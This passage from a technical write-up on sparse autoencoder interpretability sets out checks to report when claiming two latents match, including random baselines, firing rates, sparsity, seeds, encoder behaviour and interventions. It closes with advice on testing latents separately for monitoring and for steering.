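| Baseline | The same measure on random directions, with the same dimensions and number of latents | A best match of 0.83 looks strong, but is typical of chance for 128 latents in 8 dimensions |
| Firing rates | Each latent's rate, their joint rate, the text and the number of tokens | Two unrelated dense latents can have an activation similarity of 0.7 |
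| L0 | The measured L0, the sparsity rule and the dictionary width | Overlap caused by a badly chosen k looks like overlap in the network |
| Seeds | The number of seeds, and how many reproduce the pair or pattern | A pair that appears in only one run looks like a stable fact about the network |
| Encoder behaviour | Encoder cosines, and how often the latent fires when the feature is present | A latent can match a feature almost perfectly and never fire for it |
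| Intervention | The effect on the target and on other outputs, compared with a random direction of equal length | Nearly parallel directions can have opposite effects |

The sign of each cosine belongs in the report too, since every inert match in Bal's rerun had a negative one.

Most of these checks take little compute. The baseline needs only a random matrix, and a single pass over labelled text shows whether a latent fires when its feature is present. Bal's screen for silent latents used 500 inputs per feature and would have identified every inert match before any intervention. Extra seeds take the most compute because they require training more SAEs.

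The intervention used to test a latent should match the latent's intended use. If the latent is meant to monitor a feature, we should remove its contribution on inputs where the feature is present. If it is meant for steering, we should add its direction on inputs where the feature is absent. Passing one test doesn't imply passing the other, and we need to repeat both after retraining the SAE.
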